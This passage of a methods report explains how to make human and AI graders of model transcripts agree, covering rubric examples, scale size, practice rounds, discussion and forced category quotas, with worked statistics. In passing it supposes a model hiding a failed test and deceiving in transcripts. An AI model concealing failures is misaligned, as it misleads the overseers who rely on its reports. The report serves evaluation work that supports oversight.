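The same rubric shows how splitting a judgment into parts can create disagreement. Raters may score the same critique as a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one, depending on what they take its target to be. Cooper and colleagues therefore stopped trying to reconcile the strength and centrality scores separately and compared only their product.

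Examples can help AI judges too, though not reliably. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that adding examples and context to a rubric significantly improved agreement between AI graders and people, but that the effect depended on the subject and the model. When Baig and colleagues gave AI judges examples of researchers' past preferences alongside the rubric, GPT-5.6 Sol became better at predicting new preferences, but Claude Opus 5 became worse. The judges' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a researcher liked. Examples from several graders, chosen to illustrate each category, would make that shortcut less useful.

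### Choosing the number of categories

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six AI models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six existing datasets, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart. Li and colleagues compared the average human score for each item with the average model score, using the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation.

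| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxic text (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral decisions (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Answers to general requests (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

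Overall, people and models agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale. But agreement was highest on 0 to 100 for sentence similarity and on 0 to 10 for MT-Bench. Among the individual models, Mistral's agreement with people was highest on 0 to 100 (0.643, against 0.596 on 0 to 5), Gemini's was slightly higher on 0 to 100 than on the other scales, and Llama's was the same on 0 to 100 and 0 to 5. With 25 items per dataset, a difference of a few hundredths is weak evidence for any particular scale.

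The result also provides little evidence about the effect of the number of categories, because everyone could give fractional scores on every scale. A grader using 0 to 5 could write 3.7, so the experiment compared ranges of numbers rather than numbers of categories. Averaging 12 people and six models also cancels much of the difference between individual graders, which a team trying to make graders interchangeable needs to know about.

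The evidence is firmer for keeping the same scale throughout a project. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and checked whether they matched. The intraclass correlation averaged about 0.95 on toxic text but 0.74 on MT-Bench, and for Mistral it was only 0.48. Doubling a judge's scores on a 0 to 5 scale therefore won't reliably give the scores it would have assigned on a 0 to 10 scale.

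*ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests AI agents that write research reports, varied the number of rating categories. AI judges and people marked whether a report met each criterion, with or without an option for partial credit. The AI judges' agreement with people, on a measure that weights each category equally, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two categories and 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was added as a third. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart.

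Higher agreement only weakly supports that conclusion, because merging categories raises agreement almost automatically. Graders A and B from the earlier example give the same score to only two of their ten transcripts. If they only had to decide whether each transcript was a 4 or above, they would agree on seven. A would still flag four transcripts and B only one, so the difference in severity would remain, and nobody could tell A's 4s from A's 5s. More categories are worth having as long as the team can describe each one well enough for graders to tell it from its neighbours.

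### Practising on shared items

Graders can interpret the same description differently, and a practice round can reveal this before it affects the real scores. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of advice from AI models, two raters separately score the same ten responses from 0 to 3. They then discuss every gap of two points or more and look for consistent tendencies, such as always scoring one quality too low.

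When graders use a scale differently, looking for consistent patterns in each grader's scores matters more than discussing large gaps on individual transcripts. A and B differ by two points on only T8 and T9, so a discussion of large gaps would skip the other eight transcripts, even though B scores a full point lower on average. Comparing the graders' averages and score distributions would reveal this difference, and B could then reread the category descriptions with it in mind. If the difference persists, the team can correct for it after grading by using anchor items.

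Whatever the graders agree on should go into the written rubric. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored five practice sessions and settled their disagreements with a moderator's help before going on to 209 sessions. They left the rubric's wording unchanged and recorded their interpretations only informally. That may work for three people who took part in the discussion, but a grader who joins later, or an AI judge, has only the rubric to go on. For an AI judge, practice means running it on the shared items and revising its prompt.

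Teams should also decide in advance how many practice rounds to hold, because a team that keeps going until agreement looks good enough may stop after a round in which agreement was high by chance. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators separately labelled 120 episodes of AI agents at work and agreed on one yes-or-no question only 65.0 percent of the time. They then held the single meeting they had planned, revised the guideline and labelled the episodes again, and agreement rose to 74.2 percent. They didn't repeat the process to reach a target.

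Part of that gain may come from the annotators remembering cases from the meeting, since they labelled the same episodes twice. New items make a better test. Trainees can also agree with each other without having learned the right standard, so *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) compares seven annotators' judgments with those of three experts, before and after a workshop on their disagreements.

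### What discussion changed in TASTE

Discussion is harder to assess when the graders are experts who may have good reasons to disagree. In TASTE, an unusually detailed case, Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 had written three research proposals for each of 45 prompts, 135 in total, and four of the researchers graded each prompt's proposals.

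The graders first worked alone, with 90 minutes for every five prompts. They scored the proposals and rated their own confidence for each prompt as weak, medium or strong. They then formed two pairs, spent 60 minutes per five prompts discussing their disagreements, and revised their answers.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took two proposals for the same prompt that one grader had scored differently. They checked whether the graders in the other pair put the two in the same order, leaving out ties. The other pair had not heard the first pair's conversation, so partners could not raise the agreement rate simply by giving in to each other. Chance agreement is 50 percent.

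| Grader's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All scores | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise that agreement rose from 53 percent for all scores before discussion to 68 percent for strong-confidence scores after it. That comparison combines the effect of discussion with the effect of discarding less confident scores. Across all scores, agreement fell slightly after discussion. It rose only among strong-confidence scores, which supplied 65 of the 353 comparisons, so the 68 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. In a breakdown by grader, one person supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence pairs, and agreement on those pairs was only 2 points higher than on that person's solo scores.

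Some evidence suggests that the discussions did more than average out noise. When Baig and colleagues averaged the strong-confidence pre-discussion scores with the partner's scores, agreement with the other pair was 57 percent, no better than the 59 percent without averaging. They infer that discussion adds information that the separate scores lack.

The recordings suggest what that information might be. The AI model Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

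| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One grader misread the proposal | 17% |
| One grader did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

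In a short conversation, graders can clear up a misreading or point out an earlier paper, but they are less likely to change what someone values. In an exchange between two graders, one favoured a proposal as a simple first step that others could build on, while the other marked it down for lack of novelty. Each understood the other's reasons, but their rankings stayed essentially the same.

None of the causes is a difference in scale use, but Baig and colleagues didn't test for one separately. Their main measure compares only the order of the proposals, so it would mostly not detect such a difference. Differences in how harshly graders score therefore can't explain why agreement was only 53 percent at the start, and the later rise is not evidence that graders learned to use the scale alike.

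When Baig and colleagues compared proposals from different prompts, the two comparison scores often came from different people, so differences in how people use the 1 to 5 scale could matter. They suspect that these differences reduce agreement. Among strong-confidence scores after discussion, agreement was 64 percent for pairs from different prompts and 68 percent for pairs from the same prompt. The 4-point gap would fit that explanation, but it is well within the margin of error.

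The final benchmark included only pairs that a strongly confident grader had scored at least two points apart, with a limit on how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77 percent. Discarding contested cases makes sense for testing AI judges against clear answers, but a team estimating how often a model misbehaves can't do the same, because its estimate has to include the transcripts that graders find hard.

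### Longer discussions and second looks

Cooper and colleagues gave discussion much more time. Their raters scored each critique without seeing anyone else's ratings, then discussed it if their scores were far apart. A rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating with a comment explaining the change, but the original stayed in the dataset.

In a test of this procedure, four people rated all 52 critiques and two others rated some. The raters then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. They were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. On a combined measure of all the qualities, the raters' first ratings differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127 on average, depending on the rater. Their final ratings differed from it by 0.058 to 0.069.

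Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and only three stayed large. In one, the raters still found each other's reading of the text implausible. In another, they disagreed about whether a thought experiment was convincing, and in the third, about whether the original argument had already allowed for the objection. The common causes of large initial gaps were similar, but also included different views of how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. That last cause is close to a difference in thresholds, and a clearer rubric could address it.

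Some of the improvement didn't require a meeting. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, Cooper rechecked most of their own with AI judges' scores available. This cut the distance between Cooper's ratings and the eventual group average from 0.123 to 0.077. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the average includes Cooper's own final ratings. Even so, asking graders to recheck their scores takes much less time than a day of meetings, and it doesn't expose them to pressure from colleagues.

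### The case against pressure to agree

Linacre (2002), in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, criticises a common rule in performance testing. Two judges score each piece of work, and if their scores differ by more than one category, a third judge's score replaces whichever of the two is further from it. Organisers retrain judges who disagree with the others too often, and may dismiss them, so judges learn to give the score they expect others to give.

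The rule could seriously harm transcript grading. Grader A gives T9 a 5 and grader B gives it a 3, so T9 would go to a third grader. If that grader is as lenient as B and also gives a 3, the rule discards A's 5, although nobody has found a mistake in it.

To show the effect on measurement, Linacre made up scores from ten judges who never differed by more than one point on any piece of work, then fitted a Rasch model, a statistical model that places judges and pieces of work on a single line. The rating categories spread over about 40 logits, the model's unit of log-odds, and overlapped very little except with their immediate neighbours. The analysis made the judges look extraordinarily precise, but the precision came from the rule that kept their scores within one point of each other. Linacre argues that a second judge is useful only for the independent information they add, so two judges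 who always give the same score are no more useful than one.

The usual reply is to have graders score alone first and to record both rounds. *Thomson* recommends this order, with discussion afterwards only where it is needed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports agreement from before discussion, on the grounds that agreement measured afterwards reflects the consensus graders reached by talking and not the reliability of the rubric. Recording both rounds also lets an analyst see whether B corrected an error, such as by changing only T8 after noticing a missed line, or adopted A's severity by raising every score by a point.

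Adopting a common severity is less harmful than Linacre's objection might suggest. Graders lose little by agreeing on whether a hidden failed test counts as a 3 or a 4, because that is partly a convention. A second independent opinion is still valuable on whether the model hid the test at all, since that is a question of fact. Practice sessions can therefore teach graders to understand the category descriptions in the same way, as long as nobody pushes them to interpret a transcript in the same way.

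Recording both rounds can't restore independence that graders lost during training. If everyone learned in practice to overlook a certain kind of deception, they will all miss it when they first score separately, and agreement will be high. Graders who did not attend the practice sessions can expose this shared error by scoring a sample of the same transcripts.

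## Limiting how many items each category may hold

Even with clear descriptions and practice, a grader can go through a whole batch without giving a 5. A category limit restricts how many transcripts may receive each score. Grader B, for instance, might have to give a 5 to exactly two of the ten transcripts in the earlier example. B then has to choose the two most concerning transcripts, but no longer has to decide whether any are bad enough for a 5.

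### Sorting a batch

Limits work badly if the grader scores transcripts in the order they arrive. A grader who has used both 5s by the fourth transcript has none left for a worse one later. The grader should read the whole batch before scoring anything and write a line or two about the worst conduct in each transcript, because ten long transcripts are hard to remember.

The grader then sorts the batch into three rough piles of any size: clearly concerning, clearly harmless and everything else. With two places per category, the two worst transcripts get a 5 and the two most harmless get a 1. The next two worst get a 4, the next two most harmless get a 2, and the remaining two get a 3. Cooper and colleagues' raters found small differences hardest to explain in the middle of the scale. If graders of transcripts do too, working from the ends inward leaves the hardest decisions until last.

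Finally, the grader compares the mildest 5 with the worst 4, the mildest 4 with the worst 3, and so on, and swaps any pair that is in the wrong order. The grader should also record any choice that was a toss-up.

### Kinds of limit

Some limits leave graders more freedom than others. The table shows what B's scores, which average 2.0, would become if B made only the changes each rule requires.

| Limit | Example for ten transcripts | Effect on B's scores |
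|---|---|---|
| Exact quotas | Two in every category | Average rises to 3.0, and the spread matches A's |
| Cap | No more than three in any category | Average rises to 2.2, still with no 5s |
| Minimum count | At least one in every category | Average rises to 2.2, with one 5 |
| Advisory percentages | "About a fifth of transcripts usually get a 5" | Depends on how closely B follows the advice |

Exact quotas on every category produce a forced distribution, in which every grader gives each score the same number of times as the other graders. Caps do the same if they add up to the size of the batch. For example, with ten transcripts and five categories capped at two each, every category must get exactly two. Looser caps don't force a distribution, but they restrain a grader who overuses a score. They could stop a judge like o4-mini from giving almost everything a 1 or a 10, but they can't make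 B give a 5, which a minimum count can do.

Some instructions address scale use without setting numerical limits. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) told people rating AI responses to use the full scale, avoid clustering around the middle, and consider each response on its own merits. A grader with exact quotas can't fully follow that last instruction, because whether a transcript gets a 5 depends on what else is in the batch.

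### The Q-sort

The oldest developed form of this method is the Q-sort, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935. *A Primer on Q Methodology* (Brown, 1993) explains the procedure. A researcher collects statements of opinion on a topic and prints each one on a card. Participants read all the cards, divide them into three piles (agree, disagree and the rest), and then place them in columns running from "most disagree" to "most agree". Each column holds a fixed number of cards. Brown's example has 20 statements in seven columns, which hold 2, 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 and 2 cards.

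*Patterns of Sociotechnical Design Preferences of Chatbots for Intergenerational Collaborative Innovation* (2022) followed the same steps with a grid of 19 places, with only one at each end. Participants could review their placements afterwards, and the researchers asked them to explain the statements they had put at the extremes. Graders of transcripts could likewise explain their 1s and 5s.

Stephenson designed the Q-sort to study people's viewpoints. The analyst correlates one person's sort with another's and looks for groups of people who sorted the cards alike. No placement is right or wrong, and the analyst doesn't need a person's average agreement with the statements, so fixing that average in advance loses no useful information. In transcript grading, however, a developer may want to know the average because it indicates how badly the model behaved.

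Psychotherapy researchers have used Q-sorts to describe recorded conversations. In *Examining Psychotherapeutic Processes with Depressed Adolescents*, observers described each therapy session by sorting 100 descriptions into nine categories, from extremely uncharacteristic to extremely characteristic. The quotas applied to the descriptions, not the sessions, so each sort shows what stood out in a session, but every session has the same average rating. If graders described AI transcripts this way, they might learn that concealment was the most prominent feature of one transcript, but not whether that transcript was worse than another.

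### Why quotas remove differences in scale use

The mean squared difference between two graders has a part for severity, a part for spread and a remainder. If both graders must give each score equally often, their means are the same and so are their standard deviations. The first two parts are then zero, which leaves:

mean squared difference = 2 × variance × (1 − correlation)

The quotas fix the variance too. With two transcripts in each of five categories, the variance is 2, so the mean squared difference is 4 × (1 − correlation). They also remove differences in threshold, because a transcript's score depends only on where the grader ranks it, though graders can still rank the transcripts differently.

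Brown uses the same relationship to calculate by hand the correlation between a personal sort of the 20 statements and one made up to represent a colleague's view. The squared differences between the two sorts add up to 220, and the squared scores from the two sorts combined add up to 132. The correlation is therefore 1 − 220/132, or −0.67, which indicates strong disagreement. This shortcut works only because both sorts have the same mean and spread.

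### What happens to tied transcripts

Grader A already gives each score twice, so a quota of two per category changes nothing for A. Grader B has to split several ties:

- T10, B's only 4, moves up to 5.
- T7 and T9, both 3s, take the other 5 and one of the 4s.
- T5, T6 and T8, all 2s, take the other 4 and both 3s.
- T1 to T4, all 1s, take the two 2s and the two 1s.

Suppose B sees the same differences between the tied transcripts as A does, although B's free scores didn't show them. B then puts T9 above T7, T8 above T5 and T6, and T3 and T4 above T1 and T2. The two graders now agree on all ten scores, up from two.

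Now suppose B sees no difference between the tied transcripts and splits them at random. On average, B's scores will match A's on two of T1 to T4, 1.67 of T5, T6 and T8, and one of T7 and T9. T10 always matches. Expected agreement is therefore about 5.7 out of 10, and kappa is about 0.46. A single random split could produce as few as two matches or as many as ten.

| How B's scores are produced | Exact agreement with A | Kappa | Mean squared difference |
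|---|---|---|---|
| Free scores | 2 of 10 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| Free scores plus one point | 6 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Quotas, ties split at random | 5.7 of 10 on average | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Quotas, ties split as A would | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Random splitting adds no information about the tied transcripts, so the rise from 2 to 5.7 comes entirely from matching the two distributions. Adding a point to each of B's scores does slightly better and requires no new input from B. Random splitting removes the 1.17 of disagreement that came from severity and spread, but it also adds noise that raises the remainder from 0.23 to 0.43.

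Real graders will usually fall somewhere between these two cases. A team can find out where by having B sort the same batch again after enough time to forget the first sort. If B splits ties at random, the second sort will match the first on only about 5.7 of the ten transcripts on average. If B splits them the same way each time but differently from A, the two graders see those transcripts differently. Ten transcripts are too few for a reliable test, so the team would need to repeat it over several batches.

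### Mapping free scores to a common distribution

A team can also let graders score freely and match their distributions afterwards. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) does this for AI judges, using a calibration set of texts that people have already scored. The method converts each judge score to the human score that has the same share of calibration texts at or below it. If 40 percent of the judge's scores are 6 or lower, and 40 percent of the human scores are 3 or lower, a 6 from the judge becomes a 3. The researchers fix this conversion before applying it to new texts.

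Mapping takes no extra grading time, but it can't split ties. B gave T1 to T4 the same score, so any fixed conversion has to keep them together. They are the four lowest transcripts in B's order, and the four lowest scores in A's distribution are 1, 1, 2 and 2, so each gets the average, 1.5. Treating B's other ties the same way produces four scores of 1.5, three of 3.33, two of 4.5 and one of 5. After rounding to whole numbers, with halves rounded up, B's scores match A's on six transcripts, the same as after adding one point. B's new scores still include no 1s or 4s, so they don't match A's distribution either.

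*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that ties are a serious problem when AI judges rate one response at a time. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares AI judges' scores with workers' ratings, includes a Llama judge that gave nearly the same score every time. Mapping can move such a judge's usual score up or down, but it can't recover distinctions the judge never recorded.

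More detailed scores make mapping more useful. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* first combines a judge's scores on several traits into one continuous score, so two texts with the same overall grade may still get different combined scores. Averaging several runs of a judge can also break ties. The extra detail helps only if it reflects real differences between the items.

Quotas require new judgments, so they can reveal differences that mapping can't. It makes sense to collect free scores first, then have graders compare the transcripts they tied. B would need to compare T7 with T9, choose the worst of T5, T6 and T8, and choose the two worst of T1 to T4. The free scores would also record B's opinion that nothing in the batch deserved a 5. The team can check whether the extra work was worthwhile by comparing agreement under quotas with agreement after mapping the free scores. In the example,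 mapping alone gets B to 6 out of 10, so a result of 5 or 6 under quotas wouldn't show that B's new judgments improved agreement.

### Choosing the quotas

The choice of quotas matters little in a Q-sort. Brown calls the shape of the distribution arbitrary and says it doesn't affect the later analysis. The quotas matter much more when scores on transcripts trigger decisions, because the quotas for 4 and 5 determine how many transcripts get flagged.

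If people have time to review ten transcripts out of a hundred, the top category can hold ten. This kind of limit suits choices about limited places. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) had eight specialists try Attune, a system for scoring text with AI that lets users set a target distribution. Two thought a target was often desirable for grading students on a curve or screening applicants for a fixed number of places. Three found it objectionable in sensitive work, such as deciding which patients to treat first, but still useful for exploring the data.

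If there is no fixed number of places to fill, a team can base its quotas on an earlier batch that trusted graders scored freely. If 70 percent of those transcripts were harmless, equal quotas would force graders to spread harmless transcripts over four of the five categories, and most of those distinctions would be arbitrary. For a batch of 100, quotas of 70, 15, 8, 5 and 2 would let graders concentrate on the transcripts that differ in ways that matter. But if graders can tell nearly all the items apart, they can record more of the differences with equal quotas. For ten transcripts, quotas of two per category leave 5 of the 45 possible pairs tied, compared with 8 for bell-shaped quotas of 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1.

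The choice of quotas also affects how often graders agree by chance. Two graders who place transcripts at random will agree on 20 percent of them under five equal quotas, but on 52 percent under quotas of 70, 15, 8, 5 and 2 percent. Exact agreement is therefore not comparable between projects with different quotas, so a team should report kappa alongside it.

Every batch should contain a random mix of transcripts from all the models under test. If each batch held only one model's transcripts, exact quotas would give every model the same average score. Even with a random mix, small batches often won't match the quotas. If 20 percent of all transcripts deserve a 5, a random batch of ten will contain exactly two of them only 30 percent of the time. Larger batches come closer to the overall proportions but are harder for graders to keep in mind, so exact quotas may not suit very long transcripts.

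### Instructing an AI grader

An AI judge that scores one transcript at a time can't follow an exact quota, because it has no access to the rest of the batch. Giving it a running count of its previous scores would make each score depend on the order of the transcripts. A prompt can only describe a typical distribution, such as about one transcript in fifty getting a 5 and about seven in ten getting a 1. The prompt should add that these are averages over many transcripts, and that the judge should still follow the category descriptions. The team then has to check the scores, since the prompt can't force the judge to match the percentages.

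Sample items can also convey the distribution. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), an AI judge marked essays with and without five examples from the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the human marks.

| Marker | Average mark | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.3 | 6.1 |
| AI judge with a mark scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 |
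| AI judge with a mark scheme and five examples | 64.0 | 4.3 |

The examples removed most of the difference in severity, but the spread of marks went from too wide to too narrow. The human markers agreed poorly with each other, and according to the paper, a judge could match their average and spread by learning what marks to expect, without learning to tell good essays from bad ones. An AI judge given percentages for each category could do the same, so a team should check whether the judge's ranking of transcripts improves as well as its distribution of scores.

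Software has to count the items in each category to enforce the limit. If the whole batch fits into one prompt, the judge can rank the items, and a program can assign the top two a 5, the next two a 4, and so on. If it doesn't, the judge can score items separately and then compare only those in a tie that spans the cutoff between two categories.

There appears to be no published evaluation in which graders of AI transcripts had to keep to category limits. The closest studies apply limits to other material. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 AI models sort the same 140 moral statements by priority, using these exact quotas:

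| Score | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

People placed the statements in columns themselves. Each AI model ranked all 140 statements from highest to lowest priority, and a program divided the ranking into columns. The program also checked that the ranking was complete and the quotas were met. Both people and models then had to give reasons for the 16 statements at the extremes.

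Each model repeated the task ten times at each of two sampling temperatures. Two small Qwen models gave the same result every time, but GPT-5.1's sorts correlated with each other at only 0.47 at temperature zero. By the formula for quotas, that correlation corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 2.2 columns between two placements of the same statement. None of this variation can come from severity or spread, because the quotas fixed both.

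Zheng and colleagues also paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1 and ran each version three times. At the same setting, the average placements under different wordings correlated at only 0.10. Given how much GPT-5.1 varied between runs, two averages of three runs with identical wording should correlate at roughly 0.7. The paraphrase therefore seems to have changed the order itself, although three runs per wording is a small sample.

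Attune, the scoring system that Chopra and colleagues built, uses a softer limit. An AI model compares pairs of records and chooses which should score higher or marks a tie. It compares only a random sample of pairs because comparing all of them would cost too much. A program then looks for the scores that contradict the fewest comparisons. If the user sets a target distribution, the program adds a penalty for every record above or below the target in each category. The final scores can miss the target when meeting it would contradict too many comparisons, and any scores the user has fixed by hand take priority.

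Chopra and colleagues tested the system with targets taken from the correct human scores, which a team grading new transcripts wouldn't have. With these targets, exact matches with human scores rose from 18 to 61 percent on student essays but fell from 60 to 58 percent on patient triage. They also tried to reach the same targets by rewriting an ordinary scoring prompt. That raised matches from 12 to 46 percent on the essays but lowered them from 54 to 52 percent on the relevance of products to a search.

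## When category limits help and when they fail

Even with correct targets, Attune's limits helped on student essays but not on patient triage. A limit on transcript scores is likely to help only under certain conditions:

- Every grader sees the same transcripts, or a random sample of them.
- The batches are large.
- The quotas resemble the real distribution of good and bad conduct.
- The transcripts differ enough for a grader to put them in order.
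- The team wants to know which transcripts are worst, not whether any of them is dangerous.

Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from staff appraisal and psychology. In the study closest to transcript grading, AI models rated interviews with people.

### The luck of the draw

Suppose 10 of 100 transcripts show severe misconduct. A team randomly splits the 100 into ten batches of ten, and each batch's grader must label exactly one transcript "severe". This gives ten labels for ten severe transcripts, so the quota is right on average. Suppose also that every grader can always pick out the worst transcript in their batch.

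The chance that a batch contains no severe transcript is (90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91), which is 0.33. The chance of exactly one is 0.41, and the chance of two or more is 0.26. On average, then, 3.3 of the ten batches contain no severe transcript, and a harmless one gets the label. A third of the labels are therefore wrong even though no grader has misjudged anything. Each wrong label leaves a severe transcript in another batch without one, so 3.3 of the 10 severe transcripts get a lower score than they should.

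A cap of one per batch prevents half of these errors. When a batch contains nothing severe, the grader labels nothing severe, so no harmless transcript gets the label, but 3.3 severe ones still don't get it. Raising the cap to two cuts that number to 0.7, and raising it to three cuts it to 0.1. Raising an exact quota to two would be a mistake, because graders would have to label 20 transcripts severe, and 10.7 of them would be harmless.

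Caps have a cost too, since a lenient grader can leave the place empty when a transcript deserves it.

Larger batches reduce the problem for both kinds of limit. In each row of this table, one transcript in ten gets the label.

| Batches | Places per batch | Severe transcripts that miss out, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten batches of 10 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Five batches of 20 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Two batches of 50 | 5 | 1.2 |
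| One batch of 100 | 10 | 0 |

With an AI judge, a program can apply the quota to all 100 scores at once, as long as the scores are detailed enough to avoid ties at the cutoff. Human graders need small batches, so a team could first run a cheap AI judge and use its scores to give each batch a similar mix of high- and low-scoring transcripts. If the judge ranked the transcripts perfectly, every batch of ten would contain exactly one severe transcript. The graders shouldn't see the judge's scores, which could influence their own.

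### Batches that differ from one another

The same arithmetic explains the result of a simulation of forced ranking in companies. *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation* (McEntire, 2025) simulates 994 engineers in 142 teams of seven, with talent scores drawn from a bell curve. Each manager ranked the team perfectly, then labelled the worst member for dismissal and the best for promotion. McEntire compared these labels with the true bottom and top 15 percent of the whole company. When engineers were assigned to teams at random, 32 percent of the labels were wrong.

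A one-line calculation gives the same answer. The probability that a team of seven contains at least one member of the company's bottom 15 percent is 1 − 0.85⁷, or 0.68, so 68 percent of the labels are right. The formula doesn't depend on how talent is distributed, which is why McEntire's results hardly changed when a lopsided or flat distribution replaced the bell curve.

McEntire then made some teams stronger than others, so that about half of the variation in talent was between teams, and the share of wrong labels rose to 53 percent. The managers got the remaining 46 percent right, about three times the 15 percent expected from choosing one member of each team at random, so the paper is mistaken in describing this result as worse than random allocation. Their labels fell to chance level only in an extreme version where everyone in a team was equally talented, and 85 percent of the labels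 were wrong.

Transcript batches are clustered when each grader takes one model or one test scenario. Shuffling transcripts among graders takes almost no effort, unlike moving a company's engineers between teams before each appraisal. The 32 percent figure is therefore a better guide than the 53 percent figure for a developer that shuffles its transcripts.

### When a quota beats free scoring

McEntire concludes that managers would do substantially better if they could use their own judgment. The simulation doesn't test this, because it includes no ratings made without forced ranking and no managers who differ in severity. It measures only the harm from forced ranking, not any benefit it might have.

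A rough calculation for transcripts can fill the gap. Suppose the level of concern follows a bell curve and the top 10 percent of transcripts are severe. Suppose also that each grader ranks the transcripts perfectly but has a personal threshold for "severe", and that together the graders flag 10 percent. The more their thresholds differ, the more of those flags are wrong. The left column gives the standard deviation of the graders' thresholds relative to that of the transcripts' levels of concern.

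| Variation between graders, relative to variation between transcripts | Free flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 83% |
| One half | 68% |
| Equal | 47% |

When graders must apply a label to exactly one in ten transcripts, about two-thirds of those labels are correct in random batches of ten, however severe the graders are. The quota is therefore more accurate than free scoring only if graders' thresholds vary more than about half as much as the transcripts do. With batches of 50, nearly nine in ten labels are correct, and the quota would be more accurate even if thresholds varied only a quarter as much as the transcripts.

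A quota in batches of ten would have gained little on Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, which were close to the break-even point for that batch size. Severity accounted for 16.7 percent of the variance in scores and the essays themselves for at most about 61 percent, so the standard deviation of the graders' severity was a little over half that of the essays' quality. Real graders also make mistakes in ordering, which would lower the figures for both methods.

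### Quotas that don't match the material

If graders must label 10 percent of transcripts as severe but only 2 percent are, at least four in five "severe" labels will be wrong, however large the batches. If 20 percent are severe, at least half of those transcripts will not get the label.

McEntire's paper contains some evidence on this, although it presents the test as one of stricter and looser cutoffs. Changing the cutoff changed how many engineers truly belonged in the bottom group, but every team still labelled one member in seven, or about 14 percent. These are the results for dismissals in random teams:

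| Share who truly belong in the bottom group | Labels that were wrong | Bottom-group members who got no label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | 26% |
| 15% | 31.3% | 35% |
| 20% | 21.1% | 44% |

A quota that is too large produces more false labels, and one that is too small misses more real cases. Quota size also affects the paper's comparison of team sizes. In random teams of five, 44 percent of the dismissal labels were wrong, compared with 23 percent in teams of nine. The rate was higher partly because the teams were smaller and partly because one label in five is a larger quota than one in nine.

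Researchers who use Q-sorts have found that the shape of the distribution hardly matters, which seems to contradict this. In *The Forced-Free Distinction in Q Technique*, Cottle and McKeown (1980) extended an earlier demonstration by Brown. They took one made-up ordering of 45 statements and fitted it into 16 distributions, keeping the order as far as possible. One distribution was flat, several left columns empty, and one put 23 statements at the bottom of the scale and 22 at the top. A factor analysis, which finds groups of sorts that correlate with each other, put all 16 in the same group, and each had a correlation of about 0.91 or higher with the factor they shared. A seventeenth sort, in random order, didn't belong to the group.

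The result supports free sorting as much as forced sorting, since either will identify people who hold similar views. But factor analysis of this kind ignores averages. On the scale from −4 to 4, one sort averaged 1.3 and another −1.3, yet they fitted the shared factor almost equally well. If two models' transcripts had those averages, the 2.6-point gap would be the most important result of the evaluation.

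Cottle and McKeown also built their data by hand, so they couldn't test whether a forced distribution leads people to order items differently. They cite social psychology research in which people with a strong personal stake in an issue used fewer categories to judge it. If the same is true of graders, a narrow spread of scores may sometimes reflect a strong opinion, and a quota would hide it.

### Transcripts that are too alike to order

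A batch may match the quotas on average and still contain several transcripts that no one could reasonably separate. *Rater Reactions to Forced Distribution Rating Systems* (Bull, Schleicher and Green, 2008) reports two experiments on how raters react to being made to separate people. Raters found a forced distribution harder and less fair than a more traditional rating scale. They objected more when the people they rated performed at similar levels, and also when the ratings served administrative purposes. Their views of the system's difficulty and fairness affected their confidence in giving feedback and in using the system again.

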